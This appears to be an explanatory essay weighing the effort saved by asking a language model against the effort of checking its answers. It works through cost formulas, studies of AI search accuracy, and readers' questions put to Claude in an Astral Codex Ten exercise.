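The success rate should count only answers to the question you meant to ask, so a correct formula for the wrong beam is a failure. According to mathspp, the last term is the effort of turning to another method when the answer is bad. If you catch every error, that effort is $s$, and the formula is the same as for asking once. If your check misses some errors, the average loss from a bad answer is $ds+(1-d)L$, which can be much higher than $s$.

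### When the asker makes mistakes or cannot solve the problem

So far, solving the problem yourself has guaranteed a right answer. If you get it wrong with probability $e$, working alone really costs $s+eL$, and unchecked use of the model is better when

$$(1-p-e)L<s-q.$$

The model's error rate now matters only to the extent that it exceeds yours. In the translation example, if you never make mistakes, the model's unchecked work is the better choice only if an error would lose you less than 580 minutes. If you make a serious mistake 5% of the time, the limit is 1,160 minutes. If you make as many mistakes as the model, there's no limit, because doing the work yourself takes longer without making an error less likely.

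A check can be useful even if it takes as much work as solving the question. If you're wrong 5% of the time, the model is wrong 10% of the time and your mistakes are unrelated, you'll both be wrong only 0.5% of the time. When a question has a single right answer, comparing your answer with the model's will therefore reveal nearly all the errors. This takes longer than working alone, but it may be worth it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

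Some askers could never solve the problem themselves. It would be misleading to treat their solving cost as infinite, because in practice they would give up or pay someone else. If they could hire an expert, $s$ is the expert's price. If they would otherwise go without, we can replace $s$ with $B$, the benefit of having a right answer. Asking and checking is then worthwhile when

$$q+v<pB.$$

A model can therefore be most valuable to someone who couldn't have solved the problem but can check the answer. Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one has a $d$ of zero, so they should use the answer only if $pB$ is greater than $q+(1-p)L$. For example, an answer that is 90% likely to be right isn't worth acting on if it would save 100 minutes when right and waste 1,000 when wrong.

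### Setup, repair and learning

Businesses often have to adapt a model before they can use it. Rama Ramakrishnan, a professor at MIT's business school, includes the cost of adapting it in his "generative AI cost equation". The equation is part of a method for choosing tasks in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs*. According to MIT Sloan's *How to find the right business use cases for generative AI*, a company should add up the costs of using the model, adapting it to the accuracy the task needs, and detecting and fixing errors. It should also consider the damage from errors it misses. If the total exceeds the cost of business as usual, Ramakrishnan advises repeating the calculation later, because models keep improving.

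A company does most of this adaptation once, so its value depends on how often the task comes up. In the long search above, using the model saves 36 minutes each time. Ten such searches would make up for six hours of preparation, but the preparation would be a waste for someone with only one search to do.

Ramakrishnan also asks whether correcting a draft would take much less effort than creating the whole thing, as MIT's *Generating opportunities with generative AI* reports. The rules above assume that you start again when the model is wrong. If you can repair its answer at a cost $f$ instead, asking and checking is worthwhile when

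$$q+v+(1-p)f<s.$$

Asking a model can save effort even if $p$ is zero. ChatGPT's faulty OpenSCAD code helped Dan Maloney because it gave him a starting point. But repairing a faulty answer can't save effort if checking it already takes as much effort as solving the problem.

Bowman's account of when models are useful has three factors:

- how much it costs to express the task in a prompt, compared with doing it directly
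- how much it costs to verify the result, compared with verifying something made directly
- how much the process matters, as opposed to the finished product

The effort of describing a task can be enough to decide whether to ask a model. Bowman once needed to install a program but couldn't remember its name, and asked an agent to "install that x11 fake gui thing". Doing this by hand would have meant searching for the name, finding the operating system's name for it and looking up the command. The request was short and Bowman could recognize the right command at a glance, so $q$ and $v$ were both tiny. But Bowman's own programs tend to be short, with exact requirements, and are quicker to write in a programming language than to describe in English.

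Even when checking is perfect and takes no effort, asking a model saves effort only if $q<ps$. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same point about people who work with AI agents. Automatic checking reduces human effort, but someone still has to specify the new parts of the task, and they can know that an output is wrong without knowing what the right one would be.

Bowman's third factor is the benefit of solving a problem yourself. Students write programs to compute factorials because the work teaches them something, even though nobody needs another such program. If that benefit is $k$, the net effort of solving the problem is $s-k$, so the break-even rule becomes $q+v<p(s-k)$. When the learning is worth more than the effort, having a model do the work saves you nothing.

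### Whose loss counts

The loss $L$ is often the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it can differ a great deal depending on whose loss it is. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, work through an example for a wrong medical diagnosis. They start from an average malpractice payout of about 500,000 dollars and assume that:

- two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error
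- a doctor faces about one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses
- about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong

The expected payout per wrong diagnosis is then

$$500{,}000\times\frac{2/3\times 1/100{,}000}{1/100}\approx 333\text{ dollars}.$$

The figure is so low because few errors lead to a lawsuit. It leaves out harmed patients who don't sue, so it may be a reasonable estimate of the doctor's financial loss but is a very poor estimate of the patient's.

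*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a worker who decides whether to use a model and how carefully to check it, while an employer bears much of the loss. In the basic setup, the worker does the task by hand, delegates it unchecked, or delegates it and checks. A small change in ability can move a worker from one of these choices to another. Each task given to the model changes the worker's expected payoff by the same amount, so a worker who gains by delegating one task does best to delegate them all.

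They also find that a better model can lead to worse work. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour by hand, the worker gets it wrong 5% of the time, and each mistake loses the worker 300 minutes and the employer 3,000. Asking a model takes two minutes, and everyone knows how accurate it is, but the worker can't spot its errors. If the model is right 70% of the time, using it takes the worker an average of 92 minutes, including time lost to mistakes, compared with 75 by hand, so the worker ignores it. If the model improves to 80%, the average falls to 62 minutes. The worker now has good reason to switch, but doing so raises the share of tasks done wrong from 5% to 20%. The employer's expected loss, including the worker's time, rises from 210 minutes to 602.

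Cheaper and more accurate models also make it less worthwhile to check each answer, because the benefit of a check is proportional to $1-p$. In the GDPval tasks, if a model were right 99% of the time, a 109-minute review that caught every mistake would be worthwhile only if an uncaught mistake wasted more than about 188 hours of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper while human checking stays expensive, economic pressure will push companies to use AI systems without checking their work and let hidden risks build up. The expected loss from each answer may be small, but a company that uses a million answers will still have to deal with the mistakes.

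Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. They counted a reading as correct only if it agreed with experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI system's help, while the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. The clinician took 172.5 seconds per case alone and 116.8 with the AI. From these figures, they infer that the clinician spent 106.7 seconds per case checking and caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors.

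On those figures, checking the AI was never the clinician's best choice. If a wrong reading did less harm than losing about 36 minutes, the clinician would have done better to accept the AI's answer unchecked, and if it did more harm, to work alone. But the estimate of how many errors the clinician caught is very uncertain, because the 36.8% and 39.5% differ by one case.

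## Easy lookups: a language model against a search engine

One argument against using a language model for easy questions is that conventional search is as fast and shows the source. In *Against Vibes*, William Bowman makes the stronger claim that if you ask a model something you don't know, you can't verify the response without looking for credible sources yourself. Once you find them, you have the answer, so the model has saved you nothing.

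Bowman is claiming that checking a model's answer takes as much effort as searching for it yourself, or $v=s$, for every lookup. This is true of some lookups. For example, if a chatbot without search tells you that a minor poet died in 1874, you would check the date by searching for the poet's name and opening a page, which is what you would have done without the chatbot.

Other answers need no search because you recognize them when you see them. In *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful*, simianwords describes asking ChatGPT for a word that was on the tip of the tongue. The word was "confers", and it didn't need to be looked up. Bowman's forgotten package name is a similar case. So are the programming commands that a commenter called Bob, in *Generate but verify* (2025), can never remember but can recognize as correct. Search engines are often bad at such questions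 because the obvious search term is the thing you have forgotten.

You can sometimes recognize a wrong answer too, if it is far enough off. In the early days of chatbots, a search columnist on a University of Maryland site asked one called Pi what percentage of people in the US were homeless, and got 18%. This seemed so implausible that the columnist ran an ordinary search, which gave 18 people per 10,000, or 0.18%. The columnist probably wouldn't have questioned an answer of 0.3%. ChatGPT and Google's Bard also gave 18% that day, so checking with other chatbots didn't help.

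The most general reply to Bowman is that many models now search before they answer and link to the pages they found, which a reader can open in seconds. *Not so Deep Thoughts about Deep AI* (2025), an economist's post on the blog Crooked Timber, praises Kagi, a paid search engine that answers questions with links to references, most of them similar to what an extensive Google search would have found. The reader still has to check the page, so the time saved depends on how hard the page was to find. If it would have been the first search result anyway, checking the link takes as long as searching would have, and Bowman's objection still holds.

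Links also let readers judge where information comes from. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 describes a hypothetical medical query that returns links to a local university hospital, WebMD, Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. Someone who sees those four names can weigh them and learn over time which to trust. Someone who gets a chatbot's answer instead misses that practice, even if the answer is correct.

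And plenty of lookups, such as an actor's age, don't need checking at all.

### Answering from memory and answering from pages

Rare facts are a much bigger problem for a language model without search than for a search engine. The model can use only what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token it predicts next. Each passage of training text adjusts these numbers slightly, so a fact that appears on thousands of pages, such as the capital of France, has a large effect on them, while one that appears on only a page or two may have almost none. The model still learns what sort of answer fits, so it can produce a plausible year for a poet's death without having learned the right one. A search engine needs only one page with the fact on it, provided that the page ranks high enough for you to see it.

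A language model's training data also ends at a fixed date. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don’t They?* reports that when Wired asked ChatGPT about the US attack on Caracas, it denied that the US had invaded Venezuela or captured Nicolás Maduro. The training data for that version ended in September 2024. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The same product can answer from training data one time and from web pages the next, so it's worth checking for links before trusting an answer about anything recent.

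When a model does search, the program sends queries to a search engine and gives the model text from the results along with your question. This adds what Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* calls "provenance", a record of where the information came from. A model working without search can write "Wikipedia" after a statement, but it predicts that word the same way it predicts any other.

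Retrieval doesn't replace memory entirely, though. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared five AI search systems, including Google's AI Overviews, and found that they differ widely in how much they rely on retrieval and how much on memory. An answer with links under it may still contain statements from memory. The search can also go wrong. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave six models search tools, tested them on news questions, and found that the weakest step was finding the relevant reports.

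The usual test of factual recall is SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 short questions that OpenAI wrote to be difficult. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o got about 38% of them right without search. A version of GPT-4o with search scored 90% the following year.

Newer models remember more. Particle's *Study Says Google’s AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* mentions a Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. This matches the 72% accuracy that Google published in late 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, answering from memory on a fact-checked subset of SimpleQA. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that AI Overviews, which combine Gemini 3 with search, answered about 91% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly. The two sets of questions aren't identical, but Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on them differ by only about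 three percentage points. So search seems to have removed roughly two-thirds of the errors.

### How often AI search answers are wrong

Webb's figures come from a test that Oumi, an AI company, ran for the New York Times. Two other large tests measured different things. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the overviews that Google produced for trending searches with the pages cited in them. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

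| Test | Sample | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, early 2026 | 1,609 AI Overviews for SimpleQA questions | The overview lacked the correct answer | 9% |
| | | The answer was correct, but the cited passages failed to support at least one claim | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews | The cited pages contradicted the claim, disagreed about it or didn't mention it | 11% |
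| EBU, May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers to 30 news questions | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| | | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |

For someone who only wants a fact, the most relevant number is the 9% error rate. Search Engine Land reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, before Google moved them to Gemini 3, and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection probably matters more. OpenAI chose questions that models find difficult, so the error rate on museum hours and actors' ages should be lower.

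Most of the failures in the 52% needn't worry someone with a single question. An overview counts as a failure if it gives the right year but adds an unsupported remark about the poet's education, or if every statement is true but one link goes to the wrong place.

Webb and the study by Xu and colleagues also disagree about how often citations support what the overviews say. In Oumi's test the sources supported only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the study by Xu and colleagues. The two tests used different questions and checked the sources differently. Google's citations often point to a particular passage on a page. Oumi's checker saw that passage, the page's title and its address, while the other checker saw the full text. Someone who clicks a citation and reads only the highlighted sentence is in the position of Oumi's checker. Reading the whole page would resolve more of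 the claims, but it would take longer than a few seconds.

In both tests, language models did the checking and people reviewed samples. Xu and colleagues' reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts and found the other two too lenient. Oumi's reviewers had a smaller sample, including 25 overviews with correct answers, in which they found few errors.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Of the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, 7 percentage points were claims that no cited page mentioned, such as a statement that Coachella tickets were on sale at AXS. The other 4 points were more serious because the cited pages contradicted the claims. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited pages it would loop around without entering orbit. An average overview contained about 13 claims, more than one of them unsupported. If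 few overviews had more than one contradicted claim, an overview had about an even chance of containing one.

Citations seem to have become less reliable as the answers improved. Among the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, the share answered correctly rose from 89% to 94%, but the share with answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. (The Decoder says unsupported answers grew from 37% to 56% of the correct ones, but in Webb's breakdown these are shares of all 158.) If this pattern holds more widely, people have less reason to check an AI search answer than they did in 2025, but checking is harder.

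The EBU's rates are much higher, partly because the journalists checked for more kinds of problem. They marked answers down for missing context, presenting opinion as fact and attributing statements to a broadcaster that it hadn't made. Sourcing was the most common failure, with significant problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and no more than 24% for each of the other three chatbots. The questions also included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most people don't make and which gave the chatbots another way to fail.

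A bad citation can keep a quick check from revealing why an answer is wrong. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were reporting, added words to the quotation, and linked to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph that contained none of it. A reader who clicked the link would have seen that something was wrong, but not that the quotation came from a comedy segment.

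The EBU's results for individual questions are more useful for judging premise 1. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, as did 14% of answers about where Musk comes from. The figure was 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, which isn't a lookup. But the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake looks like one, and 47% of those answers had significant problems. The death toll kept changing, so a page could be correct when written and wrong a few days later. A search engine has the same difficulty, but it shows you dates and lets you compare several reports.

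These answers came from the free versions of the four chatbots in mid-2025, and current models are better. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first study, published that February.

Questions with a false assumption are another risk. The Bullshit Machines shows a December 2024 AI Overview for a search on how many US presidents graduated from the University of Washington. It listed four: George Washington, Thomas Jefferson, James Monroe and John Tyler. The university opened in 1861, when three of them were dead. The correct answer is none, but a page stating that is unlikely to exist, so retrieval could not help much.

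None of these tests had people look up the same answers with conventional search, so they don't show whether a model is less accurate than search, where pages can be wrong and people can misread them. Xu and colleagues did compare the credibility of the sites on a scale from 0 to 1, and those that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, while those on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that AI search is less likely than conventional search to retrieve popular websites or those of universities and governments. Both findings could be true, because the credibility scale covers only some sites. Xu and colleagues could score just 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the ordinary results.

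### What happens when people use them

The first experiments comparing language models with search engines for easy lookups are now mostly of historical interest. In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants using a conventional search engine typically had to look up four numbers and do some arithmetic. Others could put the whole question to GPT-3.5, which had no access to the web.

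People with the model finished faster, using fewer but longer queries. When the model was right, their choices were about as accurate as the other group's. But the researchers also included a car, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to confuse the cargo space with the seats up and the cargo space with the seats down. On that question, people relied on the wrong number too often. A current AI search tool would probably get the figure from a web page, but it could still make the same mistake if the page lists both numbers.

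More recently, two studies compared students using a chatbot, a search engine or both. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students solving academic problems took an average of 19 minutes with GPT alone, 24 with Google alone and 30 with both. *Search in Transition* (2026) found the same order for questions about English tests, at 24, 31 and 35 minutes. In each study, the students with both tools were the most accurate.

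As Bowman's argument predicts, students who used a model and a search engine together took longer than those who only searched, by about a quarter in the first study and an eighth in the second. But they were also more accurate, which suggests that the model's work wasn't wasted. The results are only suggestive, because the studies were of problem-solving rather than single lookups, and students who consult two tools may also be more careful in other ways.

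The best evidence about ordinary searches comes from a field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans who used Google on their own computers and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over two weeks, 770 people in this group and a control group made about 70,000 searches.

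When Google produced an overview, people who could see it clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. They made no such click in 72% of searches with overviews and 54% of searches with overviews hidden. But the two groups searched equally often, and in a survey afterwards gave similar ratings for how easy it was to find information and how good the results were. More than 95% hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure.

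This is good support for the first half of premise 1. If AI Overviews saved much effort on everyday searches, you would expect people to miss them, or at least to find searching harder. They may have saved a few seconds on many searches without anyone remembering by the end of the fortnight. Agarwal and Sen's published draft doesn't report how long each search took, and they didn't test whether people got correct answers, so the overviews might have made people better or worse informed without their knowing.

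A chat box can also be slower. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had people in New York and New Jersey choose a live event from a catalog of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets. Some had menus for date and type plus a plain search box, some had a chatbot that drew on the same catalog, and some had the menus with an AI-powered search box. The chat group took 26% longer than the others. People who had the menus with AI-powered search were willing to pay about 22% more for the event they chose than the chat group was. Newer models did no better than an old, cheap one.

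Allu and Kagan trace this to two problems. Without a menu, people had to guess what was in the catalog and often asked for things it didn't have. They also spent their effort on writing prompts, then took one of the first suggestions. But almost all the harm was to people who were browsing. Those who already wanted a particular artist, team or venue, the group closest to someone with a lookup, liked their results as much with chat as without it.

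Some evidence suggests that using a language model has a drawback that none of these measures would capture. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in which people who learned about a topic from a model's summary developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, even when the main facts were the same. This matters if you are trying to understand epigenetics, but not if you are looking up a museum's opening hours.

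### Search engines that answer the question themselves

Google shows answers written by a language model for many searches, so you don't always get to choose between a model and a search engine, as Premise 1 assumes you do. These AI Overviews appeared for about 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, usually above every other result. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found them on only 18% of searches by a panel of 900 Americans, who opened a cited source in about 1% of visits. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of trending searches, half of which were about sports.

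Whether a search produces an overview depends heavily on how you phrase it. In Xu and colleagues' data, 65% of searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "who" produced one, compared with fewer than 10% of other searches. Typing a few keywords therefore gets you something closer to conventional search than writing out a question does.

An overview changes the costs as well. You no longer have to choose a tool or write a separate prompt, so $q$ is just the few seconds it takes to read the answer. What remains is whether to stop there or open a page. Suppose that opening one takes half a minute and would reveal any mistake. With the 9% error rate from SimpleQA, you should stop at the overview only if a wrong answer would lose you less than

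$$\frac{0.5}{0.09}\approx 5.6\text{ minutes}.$$

If overviews are wrong 2% of the time on the sort of thing you look up, the limit is 25 minutes. A wrong answer to a question asked out of idle curiosity usually wastes less time than either limit, but an hour's pointless trip to a museum exceeds both.

Many people stopped at the results page even before AI Overviews existed, because Google has long shown weather forecasts, definitions and short extracts there. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of the searches with no AI Overview also ended without a click to another site. The UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended that way. For easy questions, then, searching already meant reading an answer that Google had picked out. A model writes the newer answers, so their wording may not appear on any page.

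Conventional search is still available. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) recommends adding "udm=14" to the address of a Google search, which removes the AI results. Agarwal and Sen assigned a third group of participants to AI Mode, Google's fully conversational search, and some of them installed other extensions that used the same setting to avoid it.

However, removing the AI doesn't bring back the search engine of ten years ago. The Legal Tech Monitor writer finds the results "still not great" and complains that products from Google and Meta flood the first page. In Xu and colleagues' data, five websites supplied 47% of first-page links, which fits the complaint that a few sites dominate. The five websites that AI Overviews cited most supplied only 20% of the citations in AI Overviews.

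In *ChatGPT is not a reliable source of information* (2025), Sethi set out to defend conventional search and ended up less sure. Sethi went through old searches for cases where a search engine had beaten ChatGPT and found some, but getting those better answers had meant sorting through advertisements, paywalls, scams and pages written to rank well. A search for critical essays on Alain-Fournier's novel *The Lost Estate* returned pages of study notes and paid summaries, even on Kagi, and Google was worse. ChatGPT's research feature returned the same few good essays without Sethi having to sort through the rest.

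Complaints like these show that search results can be poor, but not how much they have declined. Measuring that would require repeating the same searches over many years. The complaints are also mostly about harder searches. Sethi wanted several good essays on one novel. The novel's publication date would be much easier to find, since even bad study notes would probably get it right.

AI search answers could make future search results worse. The answers depend on pages that other people write, and at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry advertising, which earns money only when someone visits. Agarwal and Sen found in an experiment that sites lose 38% of clicks when an overview appears. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. If enough such sites close, search engines and models will both have fewer pages to draw on.

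## Questions that would take an hour of searching

Many questions are too hard for a quick lookup but don't require discovering anything new. You could answer them in an hour or so with a search engine, by opening a dozen pages and copying figures into a spreadsheet. The search engine finds the pages, but you still have to read them and combine the information, so a model can save far more time here than on a lookup.

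Models became good at this work fairly recently. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a blog post titled "AI assisted search-based research actually works now". Willison had wanted this from language models for two and a half years and had first glimpsed it in Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing in early 2023. OpenAI's o3, documented the same month as the post, could search the web while reasoning, which Willison thought made a significant difference.

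In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop in which the model gets a set of search results, then opens one of the pages, searches again, or stops and answers.

### Alexander's questions for Claude

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander offered to put readers' questions to Claude Opus 4.6, which Alexander considered the most capable paid model available. Alexander's theory in the post, Astral Codex Ten's *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, is that people disagree over what AI can already do because sceptics don't pay for it. They doubt it's good enough, so they never see what the paid models can do and judge AI by Google's summaries and screenshots of the week's most embarrassing mistake. Alexander asked readers to post a question, read Claude's answer and report whether it surprised them.

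Alexander wanted real questions, not traps, that were "too hard to Google immediately" but not beyond what anyone knows. The ideal question would take an hour of searching, combining sources, and doing arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Alexander promised to post Claude's first answer and not to keep rewording the question until Claude gave a good one. If the answer was mediocre, Alexander might continue in the same chat, where readers could see every step.

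Alexander also added a standing instruction to the Claude account, telling Claude to think hard and search the web if there was any chance it would otherwise make something up. Anyone can add such an instruction, but people who haven't may get worse answers.

The readers in this informal exercise volunteered and chose their own questions. Nobody graded the answers against a key, so there is no success rate. One reader doubted that the exercise would convince anyone either way. The comments are useful, though, because people who knew a subject often explained exactly what they thought was wrong.

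### A book list, a lost language and a double planet

One reader writing a bachelor's thesis wanted five books for analyzing Finnish political parties by their views on technology and AI. The reader checked Claude's list and found that the books appeared to exist, but Claude had credited some reports to named editors when a committee seemed to have written them, and had dated an article to 2021 that seemed to be from 2020. These mistakes would matter in a bibliography, but a student could correct them in minutes.

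The reader mainly wanted sources in Finnish but hadn't asked for them. When another reader told Opus 4.6 to recommend five books on Finnish parties and respond in Finnish, three of the five titles were still in English. You can see that at a glance, but it takes longer to find out whether a book will help with the thesis. The student would have to read the useful books anyway, so much of that check takes no extra time.

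Another reader asked for the most plausible theories about the origin and spread of Proto-Semitic, the ancestor of Arabic and Hebrew, given recent evidence from linguistics, archaeology and genetics. Claude barely mentioned archaeology, but described a "converging picture from multiple disciplines" in which the language most likely took shape in or near the Levant in the late fourth millennium BCE. The reader called this "a ridiculous overclaim" because the picture rested on two studies. One used a controversial statistical method to reconstruct the languages' family tree. The other used DNA, and the reader found it tentative and hard to interpret.

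The reader had to check the studies to see how weak the support was. As the reader describes it, the genetic study found unexplained ancestry from Iran that arrived between 5,900 and 3,300 years ago, and cited this as evidence for an origin in the Levant about 5,750 years ago. Only the first 150 of those 2,600 years come before the supposed origin, and Iran isn't in the Levant. The reader blamed the study at least as much as they blamed Claude.

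When asked whether anything in the answer was verifiably wrong, the reader said that would be going too far. Another commenter pointed out that Claude had also written that there was no consensus on the homeland. The problem was how much confidence the evidence justified, and the reader, an interested layperson, noticed it only because they knew how researchers had tackled the same question for other ancient languages. Someone without that knowledge would have had little reason to doubt the summary.

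In the third case, Claude answered the wrong question. An exoplanet researcher wanted to know whether a giant planet with a very elongated orbit is more likely to be a binary, meaning two planets that circle each other. Claude gave a correct answer about whether the *star* is likely to be binary. When the researcher objected, Claude apologized and discussed pairs of planets that drift through space without a star, and the shape of their orbits around each other. Another commenter pointed out that this reading of the question made no sense, since two planets orbit each other only if they are already a pair. A later attempt that included the clarifications from the thread at least addressed the right question.

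The researcher conceded that the question might be too cutting-edge for the exercise. It came from a colleague who had tentatively detected such a pair. But the researcher didn't need to know the answer to see that Claude had misread the question. People usually know best what they meant to ask, so they can often catch a misreading easily.

### Free answers and longer conversations

Some commenters pasted Google's AI answers beside Claude's and asked whether search really couldn't handle these questions. For the thesis, Astral Codex Ten shows Google recommending five "resources and approaches", only the first of which was a book. One entry named a Finnish research center and its technology policy studies but gave no title. This is harder to check than a list of books because there's nothing specific to look up.

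Google's answer about the Proto-Semitic homeland was even more confident than Claude's. It described a "modern consensus" in favor of the Levant and listed the alternatives under the heading "Discredited Theories".

The commenter pasted these answers to show that sceptics probably see AI answers quite often, not to claim that these answers were better. That counts against the theory that sceptics have no experience of AI. Alexander's theory could still be right, since it was about *paid* models, and Claude's answers to these two questions do look better than Google's. But the Proto-Semitic reader saw the paid answer and still wasn't impressed.

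Paying for a model didn't always produce a better answer. A reader with a PhD on C*-algebras, objects studied in advanced mathematical analysis, found that Claude had left a condition out of a theorem about them. Another reader pasted an answer from the free version of ChatGPT that stated the theorem correctly.

Commenters also disagreed about whether to judge one answer or a whole conversation. A heavy user of AI said they would never expect a single answer to settle a question like the Proto-Semitic one, and would probe its assumptions over 10 to 40 turns. When the user showed Claude the criticisms, Claude agreed with most of them but replied that the sceptic was judging one output, while regular users judge a workflow.

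That fairly describes how people use chatbots, but a long conversation takes time. At a minute and a half per turn, 40 turns take an hour, and the critic was confident of finding a better answer with Google Scholar in that time. A conversation also works best for someone who knows what to question. Claude admitted its synthesis was overconfident only after reading objections from a person who had examined the studies.

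Some useful follow-up questions don't need expertise. The Proto-Semitic question mentioned archaeology, so anyone comparing it with the answer could have asked where the archaeology was. Anyone could also have asked how many studies the "converging picture" included.

A retired researcher who had spent about 30 years on contract work about energy and the environment thought language models would have made that work far more productive. Learning the basics of an unfamiliar issue would have taken minutes instead of up to several days. The hard part would have been noticing wrong answers. The researcher had once asked an early version of ChatGPT about the subject of their master's thesis, removing particles from the smoke of coal-fired boilers, and found its confident answers laughably wrong.

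### Finding an item and weighing the evidence

A model can save an hour of searching by finding an item, such as a title, a page or a number, or by writing a synthesis of what a body of evidence shows. You can usually check an item by opening one page. To check a synthesis, you need to know whether the model weighed its sources sensibly and whether it missed others that would change the conclusion. You may have to look well beyond the sources it cites, as you would to confirm that no flight is cheaper.

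A neuroscience question in Alexander's comments was about how cells in the brain's primary visual cortex combine signals from the center and the surroundings of the area they respond to. The answer was good as "an advanced search function", picking out the key information from what the asker considered the best review article. But it didn't draw on other papers that complicate the review's account, as the asker had hoped it would.

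When a model reports that it couldn't find something, it is sometimes making a broad claim that the thing doesn't exist. One reader wanted a written source for how the military divides an officer's retirement contributions between tax-free combat pay and taxable pay. The model reported that it couldn't find one and suggested that the payroll system splits contributions in proportion to the two kinds of pay. The reader was delighted, having reached the same guess after a long search. But checking a single page can't confirm that no published rule exists.

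The model's best evidence for the guess was also weaker than it looked. It came from a major whose pay was about 70% tax-free, but only about half of the major's contributions counted as tax-free. A proportional split would have made about 70% of the contributions tax-free too. The major contributed from only some types of pay, which may explain the mismatch, but a careful reader could notice it without further research.

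BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, consists almost entirely of found items. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions, on subjects from entertainment to geography, to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. The question writers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them.

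A similar, invented question is "Which novelist trained as a vet, was born in a town with a lighthouse, and published their last book in the year the town's railway closed?" No search engine will find a single page matching that description. You might have to go through hundreds of novelists to find the answer, but you can check a suggested name against the three clues in a few minutes.

Models have become much better at this. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Alexander used, scores 83.7% on Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. The highest scores on another leaderboard, LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, are 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5 in November. The searches can be very long. Moonshot allowed up to 500 steps per question, and Meituan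 allowed more than 1,000 rounds of exploration.

In the earlier long-search example, a success rate of 90% instead of 80% would raise the average saving from 36 minutes to 42. But the benchmark may somewhat overstate the models' ability. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the benchmark's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, so a model might have seen some of them before. A person's own questions are also less likely to have one short answer that can be checked against a set of clues.

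### Complete lists and cited reports

Many hour-long searches are for a list, and then you need to know whether anything is missing. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 questions, most of which require several facts from different sources. The best agent at the time, Google's Gemini Deep Research, answered 66% of them exactly right. Another 10% of its answers had every correct item but also included something wrong. About 14% had some of the correct items but not all, and the remaining 10% had none.

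The agents failed in some ordinary ways. On a question about airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently contained everything it needed, but it couldn't open the file and stopped. Gemini found the right European countries for a question about freight but couldn't find the tonnages, so it estimated them and got the ranking wrong.

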